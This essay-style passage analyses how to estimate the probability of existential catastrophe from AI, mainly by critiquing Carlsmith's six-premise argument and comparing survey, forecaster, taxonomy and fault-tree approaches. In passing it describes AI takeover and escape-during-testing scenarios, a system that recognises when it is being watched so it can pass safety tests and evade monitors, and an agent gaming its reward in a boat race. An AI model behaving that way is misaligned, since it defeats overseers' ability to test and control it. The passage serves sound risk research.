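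Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures for the last two implied a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Matching the markets would require about 90% for one stage and 80% for the other, and Yudkowsky notes how overconfident those numbers would have sounded in advance.

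Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an online reference article, grants that a low estimate in 2015 may have been reasonable. It objects that a candidate who had already passed four stages would probably have had some strength that Silver underestimated, and so a better than even chance at the next two. This clearly illustrates a failure to update, but it is only one case, and Yudkowsky picked it after seeing how the race had gone.

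Soares applies the objection to Carlsmith. He argues that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about every premise will drift towards 50% on each, so n premises will give a result near 1 in 2ⁿ, or about 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspects that the format produced most of it. When Soares tested himself, his quick credences for a three-premise version multiplied to 77%, while his credences for the six premises multiplied to 69%. He took the gap as a sign that he had not fully escaped the problem.

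Other reviewers noticed a gap between their credences and their overall view. Kokotajlo's six credences multiply to 44%, but he put the risk at 65%, partly to correct for this fallacy. Ben Garfinkel's multiply to 0.4%, which surprised him because he would have guessed a couple of percent. He thought the number of premises might have lowered his answer, and Carlsmith was sympathetic to that. These gaps show that people's answers depend on how the question is asked, but not which answer is better, because a direct guess about the whole outcome has its own biases.

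Yudkowsky's harshest criticism was of a blog post by Jeff Kaufman estimating the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that all his probabilities were conditional on the earlier steps going well, as a footnote had stated. He agreed that it is very hard to imagine having seen several surprising things happen, and that this is a reason to take such estimates less seriously. But businesses routinely multiply the rates for each step to estimate what share of visitors will become customers, and he thought this worked much better than guessing the final rate. He wanted more examples of the method succeeding and failing before anyone called it a fallacy.

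The comments under Yudkowsky's post support both of them. One reader recalled that the best forecasters in a large prediction project used the method all the time. Another explained why Kaufman's footnote might not be enough. Kaufman's estimates implied only about a 3% chance that a body would be frozen well and stay frozen. If that did happen, it would probably be because cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make most of the later obstacles smaller too. Kaufman had around 30 steps, and it is hard to rethink each one in light of all the earlier ones.

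The charge has become common enough that critics sometimes make it too quickly. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* traces a pseudonymous blogger's optimism to a five-stage argument. The blogger replied that each probability was already conditional on the earlier safeguards having failed, and that people also make the opposite mistake of not multiplying when they should. Settling a dispute like this requires checking whether a particular credence is too low for a world in which the earlier stages have happened, not just counting the stages.

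Carlsmith lists the failure to update and the sensitivity to the number of premises among the possible biases in his method. But he adds that using very few premises can hide how much has to happen. His example to Soares was a prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. That requires several unlikely events, and anyone who judged it in a single step might well give it too high a probability.

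Adding up many routes carries the opposite danger of overstating the risk, as the title of an Effective Altruism Forum post suggests (*disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*). If ten separate routes each have a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe, and someone cautiously gives each of them 3%, the total comes to 30% instead of 10%. People can also reach the number they want by listing more routes to raise it or more premises to lower it.

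### Fewer premises as a partial test

Carlsmith's three-premise version, which gives a probability of 4.6%, partly tests this objection. Its final premise, which he puts at 20%, covers everything from the deployment of misaligned systems to existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith's six credences have the same product as six credences of about 61%. If he had been choosing moderate numbers out of habit, the shorter version should have given a much higher figure, since three credences of 61% multiply to 23%. He instead gave the broader premises lower probabilities, which is right, because they require more to happen.

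The test also bears on warning shots. In the longer version, Carlsmith's last three credences multiply to 24.7%. If he had made the warning-shot mistake there, judging the whole sequence at once might have raised his figure, since he would no longer have considered the world's response in two separate places, but he gave a lower one, 20%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the shorter version doesn't assume strong incentives, but the difference doesn't suggest that the longer version had made him too optimistic.

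This is weak evidence, as Carlsmith admits. He writes that he tried to keep his probabilities consistent, so he may have chosen the three numbers partly to match the six. A mistake in the six could then have carried over into the three. A stronger test would give each version to different people who had seen neither before.

Carlsmith's numbers are also too coarse to reveal a small error. Whenever all six premises are true, the three premises of the shorter version are true as well, so the shorter version should have at least as high a probability, but it comes out half a percentage point lower. He gave nearly all his credences in steps of five points, and raising the last credence in the shorter version from 20% to 25% would lift the product to 5.7% and remove the inconsistency.

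## How large the uncounted share is

The risk that the six premises leave out is the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe in any way, minus the probability that all six premises are true. Both estimates need to come from the same person. Carlsmith's allowance of a percentage point or two covers only routes that involve misaligned power-seeking, and hardly anyone else has given both figures, so most of the evidence is indirect.

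### The reviewers' products and overall figures

Open Philanthropy asked reviewers of Carlsmith's report for a credence in each premise and an overall probability of catastrophe by 2070. The table compares each reviewer's overall probability with the product of their credences in the premises. It leaves out one anonymous reviewer who skipped a premise.

| Reviewer | Product of premises | Stated overall |
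|---|---|---|
| Soares (three premises) | 77% | more than 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% |
| Lifland | 30% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 11% | 12% |
| Nanda | 9% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous | 2.3% | 2% |
| Wallace (no credence for the last premise) | 1.7% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

Most of the pairs match because Open Philanthropy asked for the probability of catastrophe from scenarios in which all six premises are true, which is what the product measures. Two reviewers could therefore have given the same answer even if only one of them worried about engineered pandemics.

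Only Eli Lifland volunteered an estimate of the total risk. He gave a 30% chance that all six premises are true and a roughly 35% to 40% chance of any existential catastrophe brought about by AI. On his numbers, the uncounted routes add 5 to 10 percentage points, or 14% to 25% of the total risk. In the 70% of futures where some premise is false, that implies a 7% to 14% chance of catastrophe.

Lifland's result can be applied to Carlsmith's estimate in two ways, which give very different results. If the uncounted routes make up the same share of the total for both men, they add 0.9 to 1.7 points to Carlsmith's 5.1%. If the futures outside the chain are as dangerous as Lifland thinks, the uncounted routes add 7 to 14 points, because Carlsmith considers those futures much more likely than Lifland does. The second method probably adds too much, since Lifland is more worried than Carlsmith about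 nearly everything. But the first can't be right for everyone either. Thorstad's reasons for thinking a takeover almost impossible don't make a pandemic or a nuclear war less likely, so his uncounted risk needn't shrink along with the product of his premises' probabilities.

Daniel Kokotajlo's gap is much larger, at 21 points, but it comes from his correction for the multiple-stage fallacy and from some deference to people more pessimistic than himself. Neither reason concerns catastrophes outside the chain. Counting the whole gap as uncounted risk would attribute to him a 38% chance of catastrophe in futures where a premise fails, which he never claimed.

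In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares puts no figure on the excluded scenarios, although they are part of why he goes above 77%. His 77% may include some of the routes that Carlsmith's wording excludes, because he writes that he is using his own concept of AI systems worth worrying about, which is broader than Carlsmith's and requires less planning.

Differences of one or two percentage points in these figures mean little. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reports in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3% from the six premises, then decided he had given one premise too low a probability and moved to about 4%. That correction is as large as the low end of what Carlsmith allows for missed routes.

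### Three answers from the superforecasters

The forecasting company Good Judgment also asked 21 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, about the six premises. They answered separately in 2022, then debated the questions as a group with some others and made final forecasts in May 2023. The group's median credences were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. Good Judgment also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which gives three ways to arrive at a probability of catastrophe.

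| Method | Result | Deadline for the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the six median credences | 0.2% | 2070 |
| Take the median answer for all six premises together | 1% | 2070 |
| Multiply the chance of AGI by 2070 (40%) by the chance that losing control of it then ruins humanity's future (6%) | 2.4% | 2200 |

The largest figure is about twelve times the smallest. Part of the difference may come from the use of medians, not from uncounted routes. In the following invented example, three forecasters each multiply their own credences correctly.

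| | First premise | Second premise, given the first | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Ben | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Cal | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 16% |

The medians for the two premises multiply to 4%, but the median forecaster gives a 16% chance that both are true. This gap arises even though no forecaster has made a mistake or thought of an extra route.

The effect went the other way in the superforecasters' first round, in 2022. The product of their median answers was 0.9%, but among the 20 who answered every premise, the median of their individual products was only 0.14%. Multiplying the medians therefore made the risk look six times larger, whereas in 2023 the product of the medians was a fifth of the stated overall figure.

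Some individuals also gave overall probabilities that didn't match the product of their credences in the premises. One forecaster's credences multiplied to 0.4%, but their overall estimate was 15%. Another's multiplied to 0.007%, but their overall estimate was 5%. These forecasters may have been thinking of other kinds of catastrophe, although the question covered only futures in which all six premises hold. They may also have distrusted the multiplication, since the survey asked whether multiplying gave a different result from estimating the overall probability directly.

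The 2.4% figure allows 130 more years than the others for the catastrophe to happen. It also requires AGI to arrive by 2070, which the group thought half as likely as APS systems arriving by then. Its wording is looser too, because people could lose control of AGI without a deployed system doing a trillion dollars of damage. That would include escapes from testing and perhaps a gradual handover, but not a dictator whose AI obeys him.

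The difference between 1% and 2.4% can't be assigned to any one cause, because no two questions differed in wording but had the same deadline and method of combining answers. If looser wording explained the whole difference, the uncounted routes would account for 1.4 percentage points, but if the later deadline explained it, they might account for none.

### Causes missing from a list

Even someone who tries to allow for missing routes may allow too little. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested a similar problem in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012). A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. Theirs, for a car that won't start, had branches for the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems and vandalism, and a last one for all other problems. People imagined 100 such cases and estimated how many belonged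 to each branch.

Those who saw the whole tree put about 8 of the 100 cases under "all other problems" and about 39 under three branches that a second group was not shown. The second group should therefore have put about 47 cases under "all other problems". They put 14 there and spread the rest over the branches they could see. Experienced garage mechanics did better, but they still added only about half as many cases to that category as they should have.

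Russo and Kolzow tested three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994). People might not think of causes that aren't listed. They might be unsure where a cause belongs, and file a bad ignition wire under other engine problems. Or they might trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important, which would be a sensible reason to keep the last branch small. Russo and Kolzow varied the credibility of the tree's source, and separately observed people listing and sorting causes. They concluded that the main problem was failing to think of the unlisted causes, and that uncertainty about where causes belonged could add to it.

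All three explanations could apply to AI risk. Trust that the list is complete should matter least, because Carlsmith says that his premises leave routes out. Uncertainty about categories probably matters more. A reviewer who counts an escape from a test as a deployment has already included it in the product of the premises' probabilities, so adding a separate allowance for escapes would count it twice.

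Everyone in the experiment knew that the car hadn't started, so cases missing from one branch had to turn up in another. But nobody knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so forgetting a route can make a catastrophe seem less likely overall. AI experts also have less protection against this error than the mechanics had, because mechanics see many broken cars and learn what usually went wrong, while no forecaster has ever seen an AI catastrophe.

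If Carlsmith adjusted his estimate only half as far as he should have, as the mechanics did, his allowance of 1 to 2 points should have been 2 to 4. If he adjusted it only a sixth as far as he should have, as the people in the main experiment did, the allowance should have been about 6 to 12. These figures only show how much a familiar error could matter, and there is no reason to think either fraction fits Carlsmith, since he had considered several missing routes and judged them small.

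In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation for results like these, called support theory. They argued that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

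If A covers two possibilities, A₁ and A₂, mentioning only A tends to bring less to mind than mentioning both parts:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

In one experiment, students estimated a 58% chance that a randomly chosen American death had natural causes. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the three estimates added up to 73%.

Suppose someone's support is 10 for "AI causes an existential catastrophe" and 90 for "it does not", which gives a probability of 10%. If we then describe a takeover, a pandemic and a slow loss of control, and these have supports of 6, 5 and 4, the probability becomes 15/105, or about 14%, even though the person has learned nothing new about AI. Listing routes can therefore correct for forgetting them, but can also push an estimate too high, and we can't tell from support theory which answer is more accurate. Fischhoff and colleagues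 had found the same tendency with cars, where people gave a branch more weight when they saw it split in two.

Something similar may have happened in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which polls machine-learning researchers. In 2022 the median answer was 5% for AI causing human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. When the question named a failure to control AI as the cause, the median was 10%. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could do this, so its probability can't be higher than the total. Different researchers answered the two questions, and the reversal could be chance. Still, subtracting the second median from the first would put the uncounted risk at minus five percentage points, which is impossible.

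Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, catalogued possible precursors of existential catastrophe from any source and added an entry for the chance that they were not thinking of something. They rated it one of the most probable sources of catastrophe, despite their efforts to list everything. One forecaster was worried because the usual rules for updating beliefs break down when the right possibility isn't among those under consideration. The entry covers every kind of risk, so we can't say how much of it concerns AI.

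### Surveys that separate the causes

Most early surveys asked AI experts for a single number. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes two that asked how likely a disastrous outcome was, one of about 550 people from 2012 to 2014 and another of more than 1,600 from 2016 and 2017. Recent studies have asked about each cause separately, though they usually also count outcomes much less severe than existential catastrophe.

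The most detailed estimates come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. It divided the harms of AI into 24 risks and asked experts to rate those they knew about. Over three rounds, the experts saw one another's reasoning and could revise their answers. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years. The table gives the average probabilities for the five risks with the highest expected severity, if governments and companies take no new measures specific to AI.

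| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The experts rated misalignment separately, at about 17%, so they thought several other dangers were at least as likely to reach this threshold. But the categories overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs in both of the top two rows, and competition does most of its harm by making other failures more likely. The five figures add up to 90%. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one would be 63%, and if they overlapped completely, it would be 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for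 a joint probability, and they warn readers not to infer a high one.

The low threshold is a bigger obstacle. A loss of $100 billion is a tenth of what Carlsmith's Power-Seeking premise requires, and that premise is itself two premises short of an existential catastrophe. The rating scale published by MIT FutureTech puts a million deaths on the same level as a threat to humanity's existence. Earlier forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at around 800 million deaths produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The survey is therefore useful for comparing causes of serious harm, but we can't use it to estimate how much to add to Carlsmith's 5%.

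The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a catastrophe closer to existential scale. In May and June 2026, the institute asked a panel of experts how likely it is that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gives this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best people at mental and physical tasks. In the rapid scenario, the estimate for a catastrophe of that size from any cause is 15%.

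Subtracting Carlsmith's 5% from that 10% would not give the uncounted risk, because the two estimates cover different events. The institute's definition includes a pandemic or war that humanity later recovers from, which Carlsmith would not call existential. It also excludes a takeover that leaves most people alive, even though he would count that as existential. The forecasters themselves disagreed about what counts as an AI catastrophe, because some thought AI was becoming involved in nearly every way a global disaster could happen.

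The institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median expert thought one was 62% likely by 2050. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. None of these routes requires a system that seeks power. They may matter less for larger catastrophes, if Carlsmith is right that people can usually contain a failure when the AI isn't resisting them.

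*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, an earlier study by the same institute, brought together people who were concerned about AI risk and people who were sceptical. Their forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100 were about 20 percentage points apart. When the question covered the next thousand years and included large falls in population or very low well-being, the medians were closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. Some of the risk that the sceptics left out of their narrower forecast may come from other routes, and some may come later. One commenter thought the study's definition of existential catastrophe covered only about a quarter of the AI takeovers he expected, because people can lose control without the economy or the population collapsing.

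The most direct evidence comes from a 2021 poll, described in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. Of the 135 researchers contacted, 75 replied. They were asked to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide 100% among the possible explanations. The options were a takeover by a superintelligent system, the two halves of Christiano's story (AI that pursues easily measured goals, and AI that seeks influence), war, misuse, and anything else. The respondents disagreed considerably and had little confidence in their answers, but on average they rated the scenarios about equally likely.

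The six premises clearly cover the superintelligent takeover and the influence-seeking systems. If each of the six options had exactly a sixth of the probability, these two would account for a third of all AI catastrophes, and Carlsmith's 5.1% would imply a total of about 15%. If the premises also covered the pursuit of easily measured goals, the total would be about 10%. Either correction would be far larger than a point or two, and larger than Lifland's shares imply. But people tend to spread probability evenly over the options they are given. If the organisers had split takeovers into four scenarios and combined war with misuse, the premises would probably have covered a larger share.

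## Ways to count every route exactly once

A list of routes to catastrophe gives the right total only if it includes every route and counts no catastrophe under two of them. Fixing an omission can easily create an overlap, and vice versa. For example, a definition of misuse limited to obedient AI leaves out a coup by a general whose AI system later turns on him, but a wider definition may count that coup under both misuse and misalignment.

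Sorting futures by their first false premise avoids both omissions and double counting. But it splits similar stories across several cases, and few people have any intuition for how likely a catastrophe is when, for example, Incentives is the first premise to be false.

Putting each case in the first category that fits it can remove the overlap from a more natural list. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, suggest this rule for sorting futures in which AI leads to the killing of nearly everyone. Their first category covers cases in which nobody meant to kill. The others cover intentional killing by states, other institutions, individuals and AI systems, in that order.

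The order of the categories affects how large each one looks. If an AI system trying to kill people tricks a government into a war of extermination, the case counts as killing by a state, because states come before AI systems on the list. The list is also complete only for the outcome it classifies. Critch and Tsimerman acknowledge that it omits extinction through falling birth rates, and it has no category for a permanent dictatorship that most people survive.

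### Adding a catch-all

The quickest way to cover every route is to add a category for unlisted routes and give it a probability. This category can't overlap with the named routes, but its contents change whenever someone names a new one. If its probability is 3% and an analyst then names a route with a probability of 1%, the category should fall to 2%, unless thinking of the new route has changed the analyst's estimate of the total probability.

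Choosing the 3% is harder, and the experiments with fault trees for cars suggest that people set it too low. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, doubts that any number is sensible. He considers a model with four safeguards, any one of which would save humanity from AI. If each has a 50% chance of failing when the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. A catch-all safeguard for anything else that might save humanity, with the same 50% chance of failing, would halve the risk to 3.1%. But if the catch-all contained four separate safeguards, each with a 50% chance of failing, the risk would be only 0.4%.

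The drop from 3.1% to 0.4% comes from giving every unknown a 50% chance, so it mainly shows how arbitrary that habit is. Grossi also worries that discovering an unlisted possibility might change the probabilities of the listed ones. This is harder to answer, because nobody can say how they would interact.

The philosopher Leonard Dung points out that a category can include a scenario by definition without the scenario affecting the estimate. For Dung, the test is whether the person choosing the number considered the scenario. A catch-all category is still useful because it makes the allowance for missing routes explicit, so other people can dispute it.

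### Using a chain with fewer premises

An argument can also leave out fewer routes by specifying less about how the catastrophe happens. Grossi took his four safeguards from *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. The paper starts from two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and each can be false in two ways.

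| False premise | Survival story | What saves humanity |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes extremely powerful | Technical plateau | The science is too difficult |
| AI becomes extremely powerful | Cultural plateau | People ban the research |
| Extremely powerful AI destroys humanity | Alignment | The systems' goals keep them from doing it |
| Extremely powerful AI destroys humanity | Oversight | People reliably detect and disable systems that want to do it |

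Cappelen and colleagues calculate the risk by multiplying the chances that each survival story fails, given that the ones above it have failed. They compare this to being stranded on an island that boats from two companies might reach. The chance of staying stranded is the chance that the first company sends no boat, multiplied by the chance that the second sends none if the first doesn't. If both send boats, the rescue still counts only once. The risk is about 66% if each story has a 10% chance of success, and 0.01% if each has a 90% chance. They think the second figure is far too optimistic and that the risk is at least 5%.

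The second premise covers any way AI might destroy humanity, including military weapons, an engineered virus and gradual economic disempowerment. Neither premise includes a condition about planning, the designers' intentions, a trillion dollars of damage or deployment, so none of these can exclude a route. Cappelen and colleagues also define a technical plateau strictly, requiring AI to be too weak to destroy humanity either by itself or when used by a terrorist group.

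Some routes are still left out. In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne mention that the United States and China might fight a nuclear war over AI before anyone builds a powerful system. That catastrophe would happen during a technical plateau, when their model counts humanity as safe. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh raises a similar problem using Kasirzadeh's accumulative risks. Many modest AI systems could create these risks together, just as a financial crisis doesn't require one powerful bank. Cappelen and colleagues answer that systems able to cause extinction over hundreds of years would count as extremely powerful. This keeps the case in the model, but "extremely powerful" then means little more than "able to cause the catastrophe".

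The broad second premise also explains less. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc objects that it comes with no concrete mechanism. Countries also have conflicting goals and seek power, but anyone who predicted that they would destroy humanity would have to say how, perhaps by discussing nuclear weapons and who would likely control them. Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries deter one another because each can hurt the others, whereas humanity might be unable to deter far more powerful systems. The reply is reasonable, but it begins to supply the mechanism that Svarc found missing.

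Using fewer premises doesn't prevent double counting either. Grossi argues that people will probably use AI to oversee AI, so much of the chance that oversight works depends on alignment. If half of a 50% chance comes from methods that need aligned systems, only 25% remains once alignment has failed, and the risk rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. This correction doesn't apply if the 50% was already estimated on the assumption that alignment had failed.

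Dung recommends combining the two kinds of argument. Carlsmith's premises give a lower bound on the risk, and the survival stories give an upper bound, because the list may miss some ways to survive. Dung's example is a world in which many misaligned systems keep one another in check. Cappelen and colleagues are willing to add a fifth story about worlds with many powerful systems, but doubt that they have missed much else. They compare their list to the obvious reasons why a friend might skip a party, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. This comparison is weak support for the list, because we know from experience why people miss parties but have no experience of surviving extremely powerful AI.

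The two bounds are useful only if the same person estimates both for the same outcome and deadline. Carlsmith's 5.1% and the 6.25% therefore don't show that the risk lies between them. Carlsmith's estimate ends in 2070, while the survival stories cover a few thousand years, and the 6.25% is only an example. The outcomes also differ, because Cappelen and colleagues don't count a world where AI holds political power but leaves people free in their personal lives. A nuclear war during a technical plateau could also push the true risk above the supposed upper bound.

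### Sorting by responsibility and intent

A list can also cover every case if it is built from yes-or-no questions that apply to all of them. Critch and Russell (2023) do this in *TASRA* for any society-wide harm that AI causes. They ask the questions below in order and stop at the first "no".

| Question | Type of harm if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is a unified group mainly accountable for creating the technology? | 1. Diffuse responsibility |
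| Did its creators expect a major effect on society? | 2. Bigger than expected |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | 3. Worse than expected |
| Did they intend harm? | 4. Wilful indifference |
| Were they mainly acting for a state? | 5. Criminal weaponization |

If every answer is yes, the harm belongs to a sixth type, state weaponization. Each question can only be answered yes or no, so every harm belongs to exactly one type.

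Critch and Russell admit that covering every disaster isn't enough to make a list useful. Someone could sort disasters by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month, which would cover them all but wouldn't help anyone understand them. They chose to sort by accountability because it suggests where to look for new risks and which policies might help.

The question about a unified group also fills a gap in an earlier scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. His scheme classifies dangerous AI by whether it became dangerous before or after deployment, and whether this happened on purpose, by mistake, through its environment or by itself. Critch and Russell object that the scheme assumes creators with a single intention, who may not exist when many companies' systems interact. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks, used Yampolskiy's scheme as a starting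 point.

Their own scheme still requires judgements about what people expected, and it gives no probabilities. Someone would have to estimate how likely each type is to end in existential catastrophe, since most harms to society are far less severe.

### Fault trees and shared causes

Nuclear engineers use fault trees that include probabilities. Each tree starts with the event they want to prevent, such as damage to a reactor's core, and works backwards through its causes. An "and" gate joins causes that must occur together, and an "or" gate joins causes that are each sufficient. Carlsmith's six premises could form one branch under an "or" gate, with other routes as separate branches.

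The method is especially useful when several parts can fail for the same reason, which engineers call common-cause failure. Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps. Each has a 1% chance of breaking down on its own when needed, and there is a 0.1% chance of a flood that disables both. The chance that both fail is

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.11%

Without the flood, the chance that both pumps fail would be 0.01%. The flood is ten times less likely than a breakdown of either pump, but it accounts for about 91% of the cases in which both fail. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, makes the same point about small shared causes in general and suggests building safeguards that rely on different technologies, signals or power sources.

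An analyst might instead count the flood in each pump's chance of failing, which makes each chance 1.1%, and then combine the two as if the failures were independent.

| How the analyst treats the flood | Both pumps fail | At least one pump fails |
|---|---|---|
| As one event that affects both pumps | 0.11% | 2.09% |
| Separately for each pump, then multiplying or adding | 0.012% | 2.20% |

The same mistake makes the risk look much too low when both pumps have to fail, and slightly too high when one failure is enough. A fault tree avoids this mistake by connecting a single flood to both pumps. Like the flood, the world's response to warning shots is a shared cause, affecting both Power-Seeking and Disempowerment.

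Safeguards against dangerous AI may also share causes of failure. For instance, a system that can tell when people are watching might use that ability both to pass its safety tests and to evade a monitor. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers ten safety techniques whose failures are perfectly correlated. If they are equally reliable, using all ten protects people no better than using one.

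*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large use of fault trees for catastrophic failure to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study estimated the chance of a reactor disaster by breaking it into smaller events whose probabilities were easier to judge. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis supported the method but thought the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group also concluded that a fault tree can never be complete in a mathematical sense. Analysts should instead try to show that what they leave out adds little to the risk.

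Counting every route exactly once is much harder for AI than for a reactor, whose engineers can list its parts and the ways each can break. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues note in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) that modern AI systems don't divide neatly into parts and may fail in new ways. They compare assessing their risks to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

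Wisakanto and colleagues start from a system's features instead of a list of familiar disasters. Assessors consider the system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the areas of life it could affect. They then trace possible harms forwards from the system and backwards from the damage. This should turn up routes that nobody had listed, but it can't prove that none are missing, and the researchers recommend leaving a margin for the unforeseen.

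They also estimate risks in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there are too few past cases to support exact figures. A band from 1% to 10% would contain Carlsmith's 5% estimate with or without his allowance for missed routes, so the method may be better for finding missed routes than for measuring the risk they add.

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts and found no agreement on the best way to model AI risk. One proposal they examined uses Bayesian networks, diagrams that link each cause to everything it affects. A shared cause appears once in such a network, and new evidence about it changes every connected estimate. But the network needs many probabilities that experts find hard to supply. The study covers only AI-enabled cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some kinds of loss of control, so even a perfect model of those risks would leave other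 routes uncounted.

### Three difficult cases

Three routes fit Carlsmith's premises badly: a coup by people whose AI is secretly loyal to them, gradual disempowerment, and an escape during testing. The table applies the other methods to these routes, assuming each ends in existential catastrophe by Carlsmith's definition. The example's fault tree has branches for a takeover by AI, a takeover by people using AI, and a gradual loss of influence.

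| Case | Method | Where it lands | Whether it can land twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-loyalty coup | Two premises | Destruction if people die out or lose their autonomy; otherwise survival | No |
| Hidden-loyalty coup | Responsibility | Type 5 or 6 if the plotters are the creators; perhaps type 3 if the whole company is | Only if analysts disagree about the creators and someone adds their figures |
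| Hidden-loyalty coup | Fault tree | Takeover by people | Yes, if the system later turns on the plotters |
| Gradual disempowerment | Two premises | Destruction if people die out or lose their autonomy; otherwise survival | No |
| Gradual disempowerment | Responsibility | Type 1 | No, if no single group is accountable |
| Gradual disempowerment | Fault tree | Gradual loss of influence | Yes, if it also makes a coup possible |
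| Escape during testing | Two premises | Destruction if people die out or lose their autonomy; otherwise survival | No |
| Escape during testing | Responsibility | Type 2, 3 or 4, depending on what the developer expected | Only if analysts disagree about this and someone adds their figures |
| Escape during testing | Fault tree | Takeover by AI | Yes, if the analyst adds a branch for testing accidents |

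The two-premise argument never counts a case twice, but it can leave out all three cases if people stay free in their private lives. It also puts every case it counts under one heading, which is little help in deciding what to prevent.

Critch and Russell's questions separate the cases better. Gradual disempowerment fits easily, since their examples of diffuse responsibility include the automated companies of Critch's "production web". The coup is harder to place because the plotters and their colleagues wanted different things, which is also the difficulty with Carlsmith's word "designers". An escape is also hard to place. Critch and Russell give a laboratory leak as an example of harm that is bigger than expected, but a developer that tests a model's hacking skills may well expect the model to be dangerous. The escape would then count as "wilful indifference", a harsh label for a test meant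 to make the model safer.

The fault tree produces the most overlaps, but an analyst can correct them by subtracting the futures that two branches share. Its greater weakness is that an analyst who looks only for failures would probably leave out gradual disempowerment, in which every machine may work as intended.

### The case for an incomplete argument

A complete breakdown requires more estimates, as Carlsmith argued in his exchange with Lifland. Lifland proposed framing the breakdown around reaching safety. In support, he compared the future of AI to a board game, in which good players aim for positions from which they are likely to win. Carlsmith replied that this was too broad for his report, because he would have to estimate the chances that people misuse aligned systems, that the future turns out mediocre without any obvious catastrophe, and that something other than AI destroys humanity.

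Carlsmith did agree that it matters whether the world reaches a state in which nobody deploys systems that disempower humanity, and that his report could have stressed this more. Lifland accepted that risks unrelated to AI were outside the subject, but thought even someone concerned only with obvious catastrophes should ask which states would be stable enough to prevent them. Carlsmith's objection doesn't apply to that narrower question, because answering it doesn't require judging mediocre futures.

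A narrow argument is also easier to test. Dung suspects that broad premises make probabilities harder to estimate, because people can judge a concrete scenario more easily than a general principle. In her 2023 review, Hadshar could assess the evidence for each part of the case for misaligned power-seeking separately. She found strong evidence that AI systems exploit flaws in the goals people give them. For example, one program rewarded for hitting targets in a boat race circled to collect points and never finished. She found weaker evidence that systems learn the wrong goal even from correct feedback, and there was no public example of misaligned power-seeking.

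The Hugging Face attack came after Hadshar's review, and a reader of the review can see exactly which assessment it changes. Someone with only a single probability that powerful AI will destroy humanity would know the attack was bad news, but would find it much harder to say how much to change that probability.
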